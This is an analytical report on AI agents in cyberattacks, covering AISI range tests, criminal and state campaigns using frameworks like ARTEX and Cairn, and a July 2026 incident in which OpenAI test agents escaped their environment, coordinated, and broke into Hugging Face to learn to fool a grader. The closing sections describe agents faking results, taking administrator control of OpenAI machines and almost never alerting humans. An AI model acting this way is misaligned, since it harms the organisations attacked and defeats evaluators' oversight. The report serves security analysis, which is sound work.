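AISI had intended the models to break into some exposed computers before they could reach the protected ones. A mistake in the configuration of the range's router let them skip this stage by making their traffic look as if it came from inside the network. Mathur quotes AISI's description of this starting point as "assumed compromise", meaning the intruder already has a foothold. The mistake clearly helped the models, so the result cannot show whether they would have got in from the Internet. But the range's builders had overlooked the mistake, the models exploited it without anyone pointing it out, and real companies make configuration mistakes too.

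AISI also had to turn off a group of Windows protections that did not work well on simulated machines. One of them, Credential Guard, isolates login secrets that intruders often steal to move from one computer to the next. Turning it off also helped the models, though they might have found a way around it.

The range lacked updates issued since the start of September, so it was at least ten weeks out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. This gave the models an advantage they would not have against a company that installs fixes within days, but a ten-week delay is fairly short for critical infrastructure, where slow installation is common.

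These gaps may explain the apparent conflict between Zero Energy and Irregular's September conclusion that Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets. A network with Credential Guard off and ten weeks of missing updates is better protected than many real ones, but it is not fully hardened. The tests also differed in length and design, so the protections may not fully explain the conflict.

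Probably the most important difference between the range and a well-run company is that no security team or AI defender responded to what the models did, though automated software did look for malicious programs on the range's computers. GPT-6 Astra's median run took nearly two days, so a security team would have had that long to notice the intrusion and disconnect the affected machines. GPT-6.2 Astra was faster. A median run that began at six in the evening would finish by half past nine the next morning, which might be before anyone at a company without night staff had read an alert. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's caution that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Irregular's results are consistent with that caution, since Astra was hardly better than Sol at evading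 security tools.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the result is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do with the public version, which may alert OpenAI or refuse to help. But it doesn't exaggerate the models' own ability. The result is also relevant to attackers who get around the safeguards, or who later download an open-weight model of similar ability, which anyone can run outside its developer's control.

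Zero Energy's size and design could make the test overstate or understate the models' ability to attack a real company. The network was small, so the models had fewer computers to search. It also had none of the cloud services for managing logins that most organisations now use, so the test did not measure the models' skill against those. But the range had no employees who might fall for a fraudulent email and no forgotten old servers, both of which are common ways into a real company.

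The goal was narrower than a criminal's would be. An attacker who controlled the research machines would still have to decide which files were worth taking and get them out unnoticed, or damage the systems badly enough to force a payment. Zero Energy therefore tests mainly the middle of an attack, after the attacker gains a first foothold and before they use the access they have gained. This covers much of what an AI system must do to carry an intrusion through to its objective, and perhaps the hardest part technically, but Dubber and Lazar singled out the final stage as the one existing tools could not complete.

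Other conditions made the test harder for the models. They had no Internet access, so they could not look anything up or download tools. AISI says that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could have improved the results, and calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' problem-solving ability, since they may be capable of more than they showed. But it does not establish a minimum success rate against real companies, where there may be no router mistake to help the models and someone may be watching the network.

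Twelve successes in twelve runs do not establish near-perfect reliability, even on this network, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. More importantly, all the runs took place on copies of one network with the same router mistake. Twelve successes on twelve differently built networks would be much better evidence of how many companies are vulnerable.

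AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. If a range has a planned solution, testers can compare the model's route with it. Otherwise, they have to read through a very long record of the run and judge whether each shortcut would have existed in a real company. For the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to isolate the network better and to test two starting positions separately, one outside the network and one inside.

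### Ranges with active defenders

AISI said in May that it planned to add active defences to its tests. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* likewise recommends testing AI attackers against active defenders.

The paper *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) compared AI attackers in the same scenarios with and without an AI agent defending the network. The defender monitored the network, closed weaknesses and responded to intrusions during the attacks. The attackers' success rates ranged from 41% to 100% without the defender, depending on the scenario, and from 0% to 55% with it, according to *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, a post by Alias Robotics, the company behind the defending agent. The company also says the defender stopped every attack in several military configurations.

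Alias Robotics has a commercial reason to publicise such a large effect, so an independent repetition would be valuable. A full test would count the interruptions an automated defender causes as well as the attacks it blocks. An agent that closes network connections whenever it suspects an intrusion may cut off employees who need them, and a hospital might find this nearly as harmful as an attack. The test would also have to use stronger attackers, because the experiment took place months before either Astra model came out.

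Still, the experiment weakens the case for generalising directly from Zero Energy to well-defended companies. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* points out that both attackers and defenders can use better AI models. If a stronger model improves both agents equally, attack success rates might change little against a defended network while approaching 100% against an undefended one. The gap in success rates between organisations that run such a defender and those that don't would then grow with each new model.

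After interrupting an attack, a defender also has to remove all of the intruder's access. In RAND's tests, one AI model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made on the same target. Any access left in place may therefore make the next attack cheaper, even for an agent with no connection to the first.

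## Attacks by criminals and states that used AI agents

Real networks have the employees, forgotten servers and security teams that AISI's ranges lacked. Attacks on them are also harder to study than tests, because investigators usually arrive after the event, see only part of the record, and have to work out how much of the attack a person carried out. A criminal who wants patient records from the dental surgeries with the faulty appointment program could use AI at any of four levels:

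1. Advice: he asks a chatbot how such programs work and does everything else himself.
2. Single tasks: the AI writes the exploit or sorts the stolen files, and he runs the attack.
3. Most steps: agents carry out most of the intrusion, but he picks the surgery and approves or redirects their work at important points.
4. Whole pipeline: he describes the kind of victim he wants, and the agents break into one surgery after another without asking him.

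At every level of the scale, a person orders the attack. The scale measures how much of the work that person hands to an AI agent, not how hard the work is. An agent may need less skill to break into a neglected website on its own than to help a spy get into a ministry.

A 2026 written statement to the US House Homeland Security Committee called the move from typed prompts to AI agents the most critical structural change of the previous year. The table shows where the main cases fall on the scale.

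| Case | Level | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage, 2025 | Most steps | Chose targets and made the key decisions |
| Zero-day exploit, May 2026 | Single tasks | Planned a mass attack |
| PaperCut attacks, August 2026 | Single tasks, perhaps more | Unclear |
| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Whole pipeline, up to the break-in | Set up the system and apparently chose the kind of target |
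| Cairn campaign, from September 2026 | Whole pipeline, up to the break-in | Wrote short instructions |
| ConnectWise campaign, October 2026 | Probably most steps | Mostly unknown |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | Most steps | Chose targets and gave instructions along the way |
| Attacks on schools and universities, reported November 2026 | Most steps after the break-in | Broke in by hand |
| European Commission, UK and Canada, autumn 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

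### Espionage with Claude, and a zero-day

In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsors. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and made the key decisions.

If that estimate is right and skilled labour was the group's main limit, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. But Claude also fabricated results. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. People had to check its reports, which used up some of the time it saved.

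Critics doubted the evidence because Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruders in their own networks, and outsiders could not check the 80% to 90% figure. The best-known number about AI-run espionage therefore comes from Anthropic's reading of its own records, and Anthropic sells the model the attackers used. The lack of outside confirmation doesn't show that the campaign was invented or small.

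Six months later, on 11 May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first case in which Google's researchers believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which targets a previously unknown flaw. According to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*, the exploit got past two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A criminal group planned to use it in a mass attack, but Google found the flaw and worked with the software's maker to fix it first.

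Business Standard reported that Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped find the flaw and build the exploit. The researchers inferred this from the exploit's structure and content, and they did not think the model was Google's Gemini. If they were right, the scenario's first two claims, that AI can find an unknown flaw and turn it into a working attack, no longer rested only on tests. But the AI performed only these tasks, and the attack never took place. The Next Web's headline said that Google had stopped the attack before it started, while Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says only that the discovery "may have prevented" it.

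### The "first fully autonomous cyberattack"

In November 2026 Google reported finding a system called exploit_agent that an attacker had left on a server, open to anyone on the Internet. The system, which connected several language models, compared a program's code before and after a published security fix, worked out which flaw the fix had removed, wrote an exploit, and launched it at sites that might still have the flaw. According to Information Age, it could do all this without a person's approval.

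Coverage of this discovery varies in how much it claims. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* (2026) has the boldest wording. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, made a narrower claim to Information Age, calling it the first example her group had identified of an attacker using language models to automate discovering a flaw, writing the exploit, and using it to gain unauthorised access to organisations. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more cautious still. He said the system was "set up" to go from a published fix to an "attempted break-in" without a person steering each step.

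Costello's wording fits the public details best. Vanderlee's statement implies that the system got into real organisations, but the press accounts name no victims and give no number of successful break-ins. Business Standard describes what the system was designed to do and says that other programs on the server could support later stages, such as exploring the victim's network, but it doesn't establish that the system ever completed an attack.

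"Fully autonomous" also leaves out what the operator did. Somebody built or installed the system, connected the models, and apparently wanted to target French media, entertainment and education sites. Comments in Russian suggest that a Russian speaker wrote or ran it. The flaws were n-days, meaning they were already publicly known, so exploit_agent is evidence that criminals have automated the exploitation of known flaws before they are patched, but not the discovery of unknown ones.

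"First" here means the first case Google identified, and it covers only attacks that people ordered AI agents to carry out. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation had already broken into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

The PaperCut attacks in August show how little time defenders already had to fix newly published flaws. Two flaws in the company's software for managing office printers became public that month. Business Standard reports that security researchers built working exploits within a day, and TechRadar reports that a campaign launched four days after the announcement hit hundreds of organisations. The attacker probably used AI to build and test exploits and to choose targets. A company that installs updates once a month could easily have been too late, although human attackers have also sometimes exploited new flaws within days.

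### A hundred break-ins for about $5,000

Another careless attacker left a much fuller record. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, searched for open control panels of Cairn, a free program that divides a problem among AI agents and lets them share results. He found about two dozen copies that hackers were using, and he could watch the agents work. Reuters examined the records of the busiest hacker, a Chinese speaker, and The Business Times published the Reuters report as *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*.

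The hacker had started on 25 September with instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. By mid-October his agents had attacked more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops, and broken into sites belonging to more than 100 companies. At one large company, the agents found no weakness in the main application, which would have stopped a conventional worm. They then searched for other systems connected with the company, found a control panel, and spent hours working out how to exploit a subtle fault in it.

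The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) reports NorForge's estimates that each attempt in the campaign cost about $5 and around 10% succeeded. The invented agent in the earlier argument about cheap copies also cost $5 per attempt, but succeeded only once in a thousand. The real agents used an estimated $5,000 worth of tokens, or about $50 per break-in. This leaves out the hacker's time and servers, but even if the true cost was ten times higher, a break-in would still have cost only about $500.

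The campaign is also good evidence that one person can run many attacks at once. A successful attack took just under 23 hours on average, so 100 of them would take more than three months if run one after another. The hacker's agents completed them in about three weeks, along with more than a thousand failed attempts.

The number of real break-ins is less certain. The total comes largely from records on the hacker's panels, and GTG-1002's experience with Claude shows that agents may report successes they did not have. The farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged incidents, and the engine maker Cummins said it was investigating. SharkNinja said the affected site carried only product support information. The Next Web could not independently confirm all the intrusions, and Reuters could not determine how much data the hacker had taken,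 if any.

Fagerland regards the campaign as proof that agents can carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without human intervention. This is a fair description of how they got in, but the apparent aim was to keep access to shops and payment systems for later use, and nobody has shown that the agents went on to steal money. The evidence therefore doesn't establish an end-to-end attack under the stricter definition, which includes achieving the final objective. Fagerland also saw a second hacker steal a large collection of credit card data and a third tell agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange, but Reuters does not say how much of the card theft the agents did or whether the robbery worked.

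The hackers left their agents' control panels open. *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* reports that the panels displayed controls for stopping projects and sending agents to different targets. Anyone who found a panel might therefore have been able to take control of the agents, although NorForge did not test whether strangers could use the controls.

### ARTEX and the 2,250 tenants

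ARTEX, another free program, became the most notorious tool of the autumn. Its developer presented it as a tool for penetration testing, which means attacking an organisation with its permission to find weaknesses. One agent plans an intrusion and divides the work among other agents, which record what they learn in one place. ARTEX does not include a language model, so the user connects one.

The developer posted ARTEX publicly in July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. International Business Times Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) describes the alert the FBI issued on 13 November. Various attackers had used the program since at least August, and in early November more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels were reachable from the Internet, though some of these installations may belong to legitimate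 testers.

According to the FBI's alert, intruders in the fastest cases went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access, such as an administrator's, in under three hours. Microsoft had given the same figure three weeks earlier for a group it calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state. The FBI may have been describing the same intrusions, so its figure may not independently confirm Microsoft's.

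Microsoft also blamed Storm-0940 for the largest incident in the alert, in which somebody stole a credential belonging to a Microsoft 365 backup program. ConnectWise sells the program, mostly through IT firms that look after smaller companies. Each customer gives the program wide access to its own Microsoft 365 environment, or *tenant*, so the stolen credential worked at every tenant that had approved the program.

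The FBI said the incident involved "attempted authentication" against more than 2,250 tenants, according to Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* (2026). Some accounts imply that the attackers got into that many tenants, but those accounts do not show it. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) traced some of the confusion to the news site CyberScoop, which quoted Microsoft as saying the group used ARTEX "to reach" the tenants. Microsoft's own post said "to attempt to sign-in" to them. Huntress, a security company that monitors many small businesses, published lower figures for what it could see itself.

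| Number of tenants | What it counts | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2,250 | Attempted sign-ins | Microsoft |
| Almost 1,000 | Sign-in activity from the attackers' address, successful or not | Huntress |
| More than 300 | Successful sign-ins among those | Huntress |
| 162 | Unauthorised access that Huntress had confirmed by 16 October | Huntress |

The number of compromised tenants is unknown. Microsoft pointed out that even a successful sign-in does not show that the attackers read or copied anything. ConnectWise can't check because it can't see into its customers' tenants, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026).

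It is also unclear how much the AI contributed. CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* opens by saying the group used the AI tool to compromise ConnectWise itself. But Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that nobody has established how the credential was stolen, and Microsoft describes the attackers using ARTEX after they had the credential.

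The mass sign-ins may not have needed AI either. In Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026), Huntress says the sign-ins went through the tenants in a fixed order, a few seconds apart, which suggests a script working through a list. Huntress saw them over 2 hours and 21 minutes on 15 October. If the attackers tried all 2,250 tenants in that time, they tried one about every four seconds, which also fits a script.

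Microsoft's summary gives a much higher speed of 2,900 attempts per minute, which would have completed the whole list in less than a minute. That figure seems to come from a separate attack. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) reports that 2,900 failures per minute was the peak of an attempt to guess passwords at eight organisations, which produced more than 151,000 failed logins and no successes.

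The two parts of the campaign with the best public numbers are weak evidence of what AI agents can do. One failed completely, and the other depended on a stolen credential, and a simple script could have carried it out. The intrusions that gained privileged access within three hours are better evidence, and Microsoft says the group gained lasting access at many organisations. But the public accounts give few details of how the agents did this or how often a person intervened.

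In South Korea, an attacker used ARTEX to help steal the personal data of about 67,000 people from financial institutions that lacked basic protections such as two-factor authentication. A notice in *Counter Adversary Operations*, from the security company CrowdStrike, confirms the data theft but attributes the campaign to an unknown attacker. CrowdStrike later said the suspect was probably one person in China.

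### Vapor Panda's three totals

On 17 October another group, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China, began using ARTEX for espionage. Over the next 11 days, a single ARTEX controller attacked organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecom companies and American defence firms. Different reports put the number of victims at more than 200, about 140 or nine.

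The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations. CrowdStrike judged that about 70% of them, roughly 140, had either certainly suffered an intrusion or showed signs of one, which it rated with moderate confidence. It confirmed what the attackers did after getting in, such as installing a hidden way back, at nine organisations. That count is therefore a minimum, and outsiders can't check the expert judgement behind the figure of 140.

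Transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered show that a person stayed in charge, although the agents did much of the work. The operator told the agents in Chinese to collect administrators' passwords and find computers without CrowdStrike's security software. For an attack on a Greek government body, he gave them a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory, which contained security keys that apparently nobody had changed since. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the agents used these keys to read mailboxes, then found a way to reach the internal network.

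Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on hacking groups, said that a person typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The command rate doesn't measure progress, since an agent may try dozens of useless things. In a single intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, roughly 19 times as many as GPT-6.2 Astra used in its median run on AISI's Zero Energy range. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that an agent framework can get results from a weaker model by using much more computing power.

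Vapor Panda ran ARTEX mostly on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* suggests that the group may have cut its costs by running language models on its own computers. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so OpenAI's safeguards on Astra would not have hindered this campaign much.

### Three public authorities

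On 19 November the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, confirmed what it called "an AI generated cyber campaign". It had detected the attack on 22 October and temporarily shut down several applications. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools had enabled an attack on the government's welfare and pensions department that forced some services offline the week before. Canada made a similar announcement the same day.

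Canada's statements were the most detailed and the most cautious. Officials had detected unauthorised activity in government networks over several weeks. The foreign minister, Anita Anand, said it "appears to be" the result of attackers using AI-enabled tools. Her department discovered a breach of the export permit system on 25 November and restored the system three days later. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* notes that the government did not identify the attackers or say whether they had taken any information.

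None of these officials said whether AI had found a flaw, written an exploit or run the intrusion. "AI generated" could mean anything from a criminal using a chatbot to a pipeline of agents carrying out the attack. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* adds that CERT-EU, which protects the EU institutions, reportedly detected ARTEX in the attack on the Commission. If so, agents probably carried out several steps, but the detection alone does not show how closely a person directed them.

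The disruption was temporary, and defenders' decisions caused some of it. The Commission shut down applications, and Canada warned that it might take websites offline while it installed patches. An attack can therefore interrupt public services without destroying anything, but this harm is far smaller than the damage NotPetya caused.

### Whether the campaigns were connected

No investigator or government named here has published evidence that a common group or AI system coordinated these attacks, though they happened within a few weeks. CrowdStrike considers Vapor Panda's campaign separate from Storm-0940's campaign and from the South Korean thefts. Canada did not link its breach to the attacks in Britain and at the Commission. Help Net Security mentions other incidents in the same weeks, including a breach at a US Treasury bureau and an attack on Czech government websites, but does not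 say that AI was involved in those two.

A shared tool is a simpler explanation. Several groups began using the same free program within months of its publication, as often happens with hacking tools. Microsoft has also seen hackers linked to North Korea use ARTEX, and they are unlikely to share a commander with a Chinese ministry's spies. Investigators may have missed some connections, particularly between groups linked to China, but the evidence supports many independent attacks at once rather than a coordinated global campaign.

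The same is true of CyberStrikeAI, a free agent framework that appears in two investigations. The security company Kaspersky found it in attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. According to NDTV, another company, TrendAI, found 44 agents that had checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan. TrendAI also described two other cases in which people used AI to plan attacks and write tools. It did not establish that the same people were behind any two of the three cases.

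Within each campaign, one agent planned, others carried out tasks, and they shared what they learned. This coordination is a limited form of the scenario's fifth claim, because a person set the aim before the agents divided up the work. But the attacks on different victims hardly depended on one another. If the agents failed at one online shop, that did not hurt the hacker's chances at the next. No campaign shows agents timing attacks in several countries so that the attacks strengthen each other.

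### How investigators infer that AI was involved

The best evidence comes from attackers' own records. Fagerland could read the tasks that hackers gave their agents, and CrowdStrike had transcripts of an operator's instructions. An AI developer's logs can be just as detailed, but only the developer can read them, which is why critics had so little to check in the GTG-1002 case.

Without such records, investigators rely on indirect signs. TrendAI took the fact that each organisation had a report in the same format, with its own log of evidence, as a sign of a structured, automated process. In the May zero-day case, Google relied on the form of the code. This is weaker evidence, because an AI might only have tidied up an exploit that a person wrote, and people can write code that looks like a model's.

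Speed is another common sign of an AI agent, though ordinary programs such as Slammer have been fast too. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Google's researchers saw ARTEX produce 27 events in 23 seconds. A better sign is an intruder that fails, quickly works out why and tries something different, as Vapor Panda's agents did.

Identifying the model an attacker used is harder still. In the Cairn campaign, NorForge found a component named after both Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and a DeepSeek model. Fagerland inferred that the hacker was using the two together. Claude Code can run with another company's model, so the name does not show that a Claude model did any of the hacking. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* says it is very difficult to determine which models he used.

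Many of these reports come from companies that sell protection, which have a reason to publish details that make the threat look new and their products look necessary. CrowdStrike's account includes an operator who wanted to avoid computers running CrowdStrike's software, and National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) recommends installing that kind of software. The advice may still be sound, and the operator's instruction is probably good evidence that he feared detection.

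CrowdStrike also counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month had ended. Some of that increase is probably real, but investigators who know the traces that ARTEX leaves will also recognise attacks they would earlier have attributed to people. Their sample also over-represents hackers who leave their control panels open, because they are easy to find. A skilled intelligence service that hides its agents well may not appear in any of these reports.

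### Old methods at greater speed

Most of these attacks relied on methods that defenders already knew. The ConnectWise intruders had a stolen credential, the South Korean victims lacked two-factor authentication, and exploit_agent depended on sites that had not installed a fix. Meyers says the main danger is the speed and scale of existing methods, not an entirely new form of attack. Canada's government likewise said many of the techniques and flaws were well known. Nicholas Butts, a Microsoft official, told NDTV that even state hackers' use of AI was still far from the level of the best humans.

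This fits the argument that cheap copies of a moderately good attacker matter more than one brilliant attacker. Vanderlee expects wider reach to make up for a lower success rate, as it did in the Cairn campaign.

The May exploit was an exception because it used an unknown flaw, and the Cairn agents may also have found some weaknesses nobody had recorded. According to Business Standard, Google counted an average of 8 zero-day exploits a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. The rise is consistent with attackers using AI to find flaws, but the count does not separate flaws found by AI from those found by people, and the unusually high August level may not last.

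Google's researchers say that the current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", and they expect spies who need to stay hidden to use them selectively. A burst of 151,000 failed logins is hard to miss for any company that monitors its systems. Many exploits written by AI don't work, though defenders still lose time checking them. These problems resemble the weakness at evasion that Irregular found in its tests, and they limit attackers who want one well-guarded target more than those who can move on to another.

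Some attackers succeeded by giving agents only part of the job. The CyberWire describes an earlier Google case in which a criminal took under six hours to build and launch a campaign with agents and collect thousands of login credentials. The speed is impressive, but repetitive work like this benefits most from automation.

In Kaspersky's case, the whole operation took more than two weeks, but the agent's main bursts of activity add up to about six hours. The attackers broke into a server by hand, explored for about a day, and then did nothing visible for two weeks. Once they installed the agent, it secured its access and examined the machine within two minutes, then spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later it spread to other computers and copied a database in less than an hour.

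Kaspersky's timeline supports the objection that skilled labour is not always the bottleneck. An agent twice as fast would have saved those attackers about three hours. The two weeks of inactivity may have been deliberate caution, or the operators may have been busy with other victims. If they were busy, agents that could also choose when to proceed would have shortened the attack far more than faster agents would have.

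## Incidents in which AI agents attacked or cooperated without being told to

The hackers who used Cairn and ARTEX left much of the work to their agents, but a person always chose the goal. In July 2026, hundreds of agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to attack the company or work together. The incident is the best evidence so far on coordination that no person ordered, which is the most speculative part of the scenario.

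OpenAI and Hugging Face published accounts of the incident, and OpenAI also gave three outside researchers access for six days. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

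### From impossible tasks to a break-in

OpenAI was running a capture-the-flag test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to get the flag from a program by exploiting a particular flaw. From 7 July, it launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking so it could measure their full ability.

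Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's designers estimate that in 30% to 40% of the programs, the intended flaw cannot be used to get the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

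On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same internal software service and left a message there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

The agents also got out of their test environment and onto the Internet. On 10 July one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. The next day, agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws to start running commands on Hugging Face's servers, less than three days after the first message. About 700 agents took part in the attack. They gained control of parts of several internal systems, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found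 no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

In one real intrusion, AI agents found unknown flaws, built exploits and moved through a company's network without human direction. It is less clear whether they achieved their objective. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the agents "successfully completed" their objectives. But they were looking for help with ExploitGym, and OpenAI says in its own summary that the attack did not improve their scores. Wijk and his colleagues likewise found that interest in the attack fell partly because it produced nothing useful for the test.

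### How the agents worked together

Agents first used the message board to ask for help, and within a day they were using it to divide up work. The agent that founded the board was running low on computing budget when another agent arrived with the same impossible task and a much larger budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the newcomer became a coordinator. While active, it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to the coordinator.

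This coordinator played only a small part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agent that first ran commands on the company's servers and a few other agents took over the coordinating role, directing agents to separate parts of the intrusion. Agents claimed jobs, asked others to hold off, and announced plans so that others could object. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents started using cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message.

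Some agents gave up their own chances on the test to get information for the rest. Early on, one agent agreed to another's request to try to force its own test machine to restart. Its record ends soon afterwards, and other agents warned against repeating the experiment. Later, agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to run risky experiments.

The agents often failed to coordinate. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered. Agents also overwrote one another's files, and one flooded a shared channel and ignored requests to pause. Human teams make similar mistakes, but 700 attackers who get in one another's way accomplish less than their number suggests.

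Even so, this incident is much closer to the scenario's fifth claim than the criminal frameworks are, because no programmer had designed the division of labour. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. However, OpenAI trains some of its models to delegate work to other agents on the same task, and it believes this habit spread to agents that were supposed to be alone.

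The agents also started with most of what they would have to obtain themselves in a global campaign. OpenAI supplied their computing power and, unintentionally, a place to communicate. The test gave them a common problem, and about 95% of the attackers were copies of one unreleased research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They focused on one company for a few days and did not have to stay hidden for months or synchronize attacks in several countries.

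The agents also depended heavily on a few members of the group. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped simultaneously, including the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and his colleagues think an outside process probably ended them. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply, though the lack of useful results also contributed.

### What the agents were after

Soon after they began talking, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting anything. They didn't simply submit it, because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected a grader to check how they had obtained it. They then attacked Hugging Face, largely to learn how to fool that grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the flag alone would have earned full marks.

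Wijk and his colleagues used AI to classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or credentials | 66 |
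| Exploration in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Learning about the grader was the main reason in about 60% of cases, and finding solutions or earlier attempts was the main reason in about 30%. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the second, describing looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. Both were ways of passing the test, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds.

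The figures in the table are less certain than they look. GPT-5.6 Sol did the classifying, although copies of it had joined the attack, and the investigators did not have time to check its work in detail. They warn that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, which may have made the motives look more innocent. A model's written reasoning also does not reliably show what determines its behaviour.

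In many passages of the transcripts that Wijk and his colleagues read in August, agents acknowledged that Hugging Face was outside their task, and in some they questioned whether the attack was ethical. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in anyway. Early reports had suggested that the agents didn't realise they were doing anything wrong. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the AI did not know it was hacking, and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira may be right that there was no destructive intent.

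A few agents refused. One wrote that breaking into the servers was "clearly unethical" and stayed out. In another case, one agent suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to his data, and a second vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security). Both agents respected this limit but continued an attack far more serious than an email. The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human to what was happening, and none that actually alerted one.

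In at least 96 transcripts, agents faked results, apparently to test on a small scale a technique for misleading the grader. Agents also often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, but rarely about hiding from people. This is only slightly reassuring for security teams, because people usually learn of an intrusion from an automatic check.

### How the attack came to light

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system for sorting security alerts connected several signs of an intrusion. Staff then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. They had to use an open-weight model because the commercial models they tried first refused to process the attackers' commands. A later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging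 Face* (2026), dates the first recovered action to 9 July, two days before the agents got in.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI still had not realised that the attackers were its own agents. The agents had turned back to OpenAI's systems, and by 19 July they had administrator control of a group of research computers. An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that they had carried out the attack.

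OpenAI then shut down the evaluation and removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

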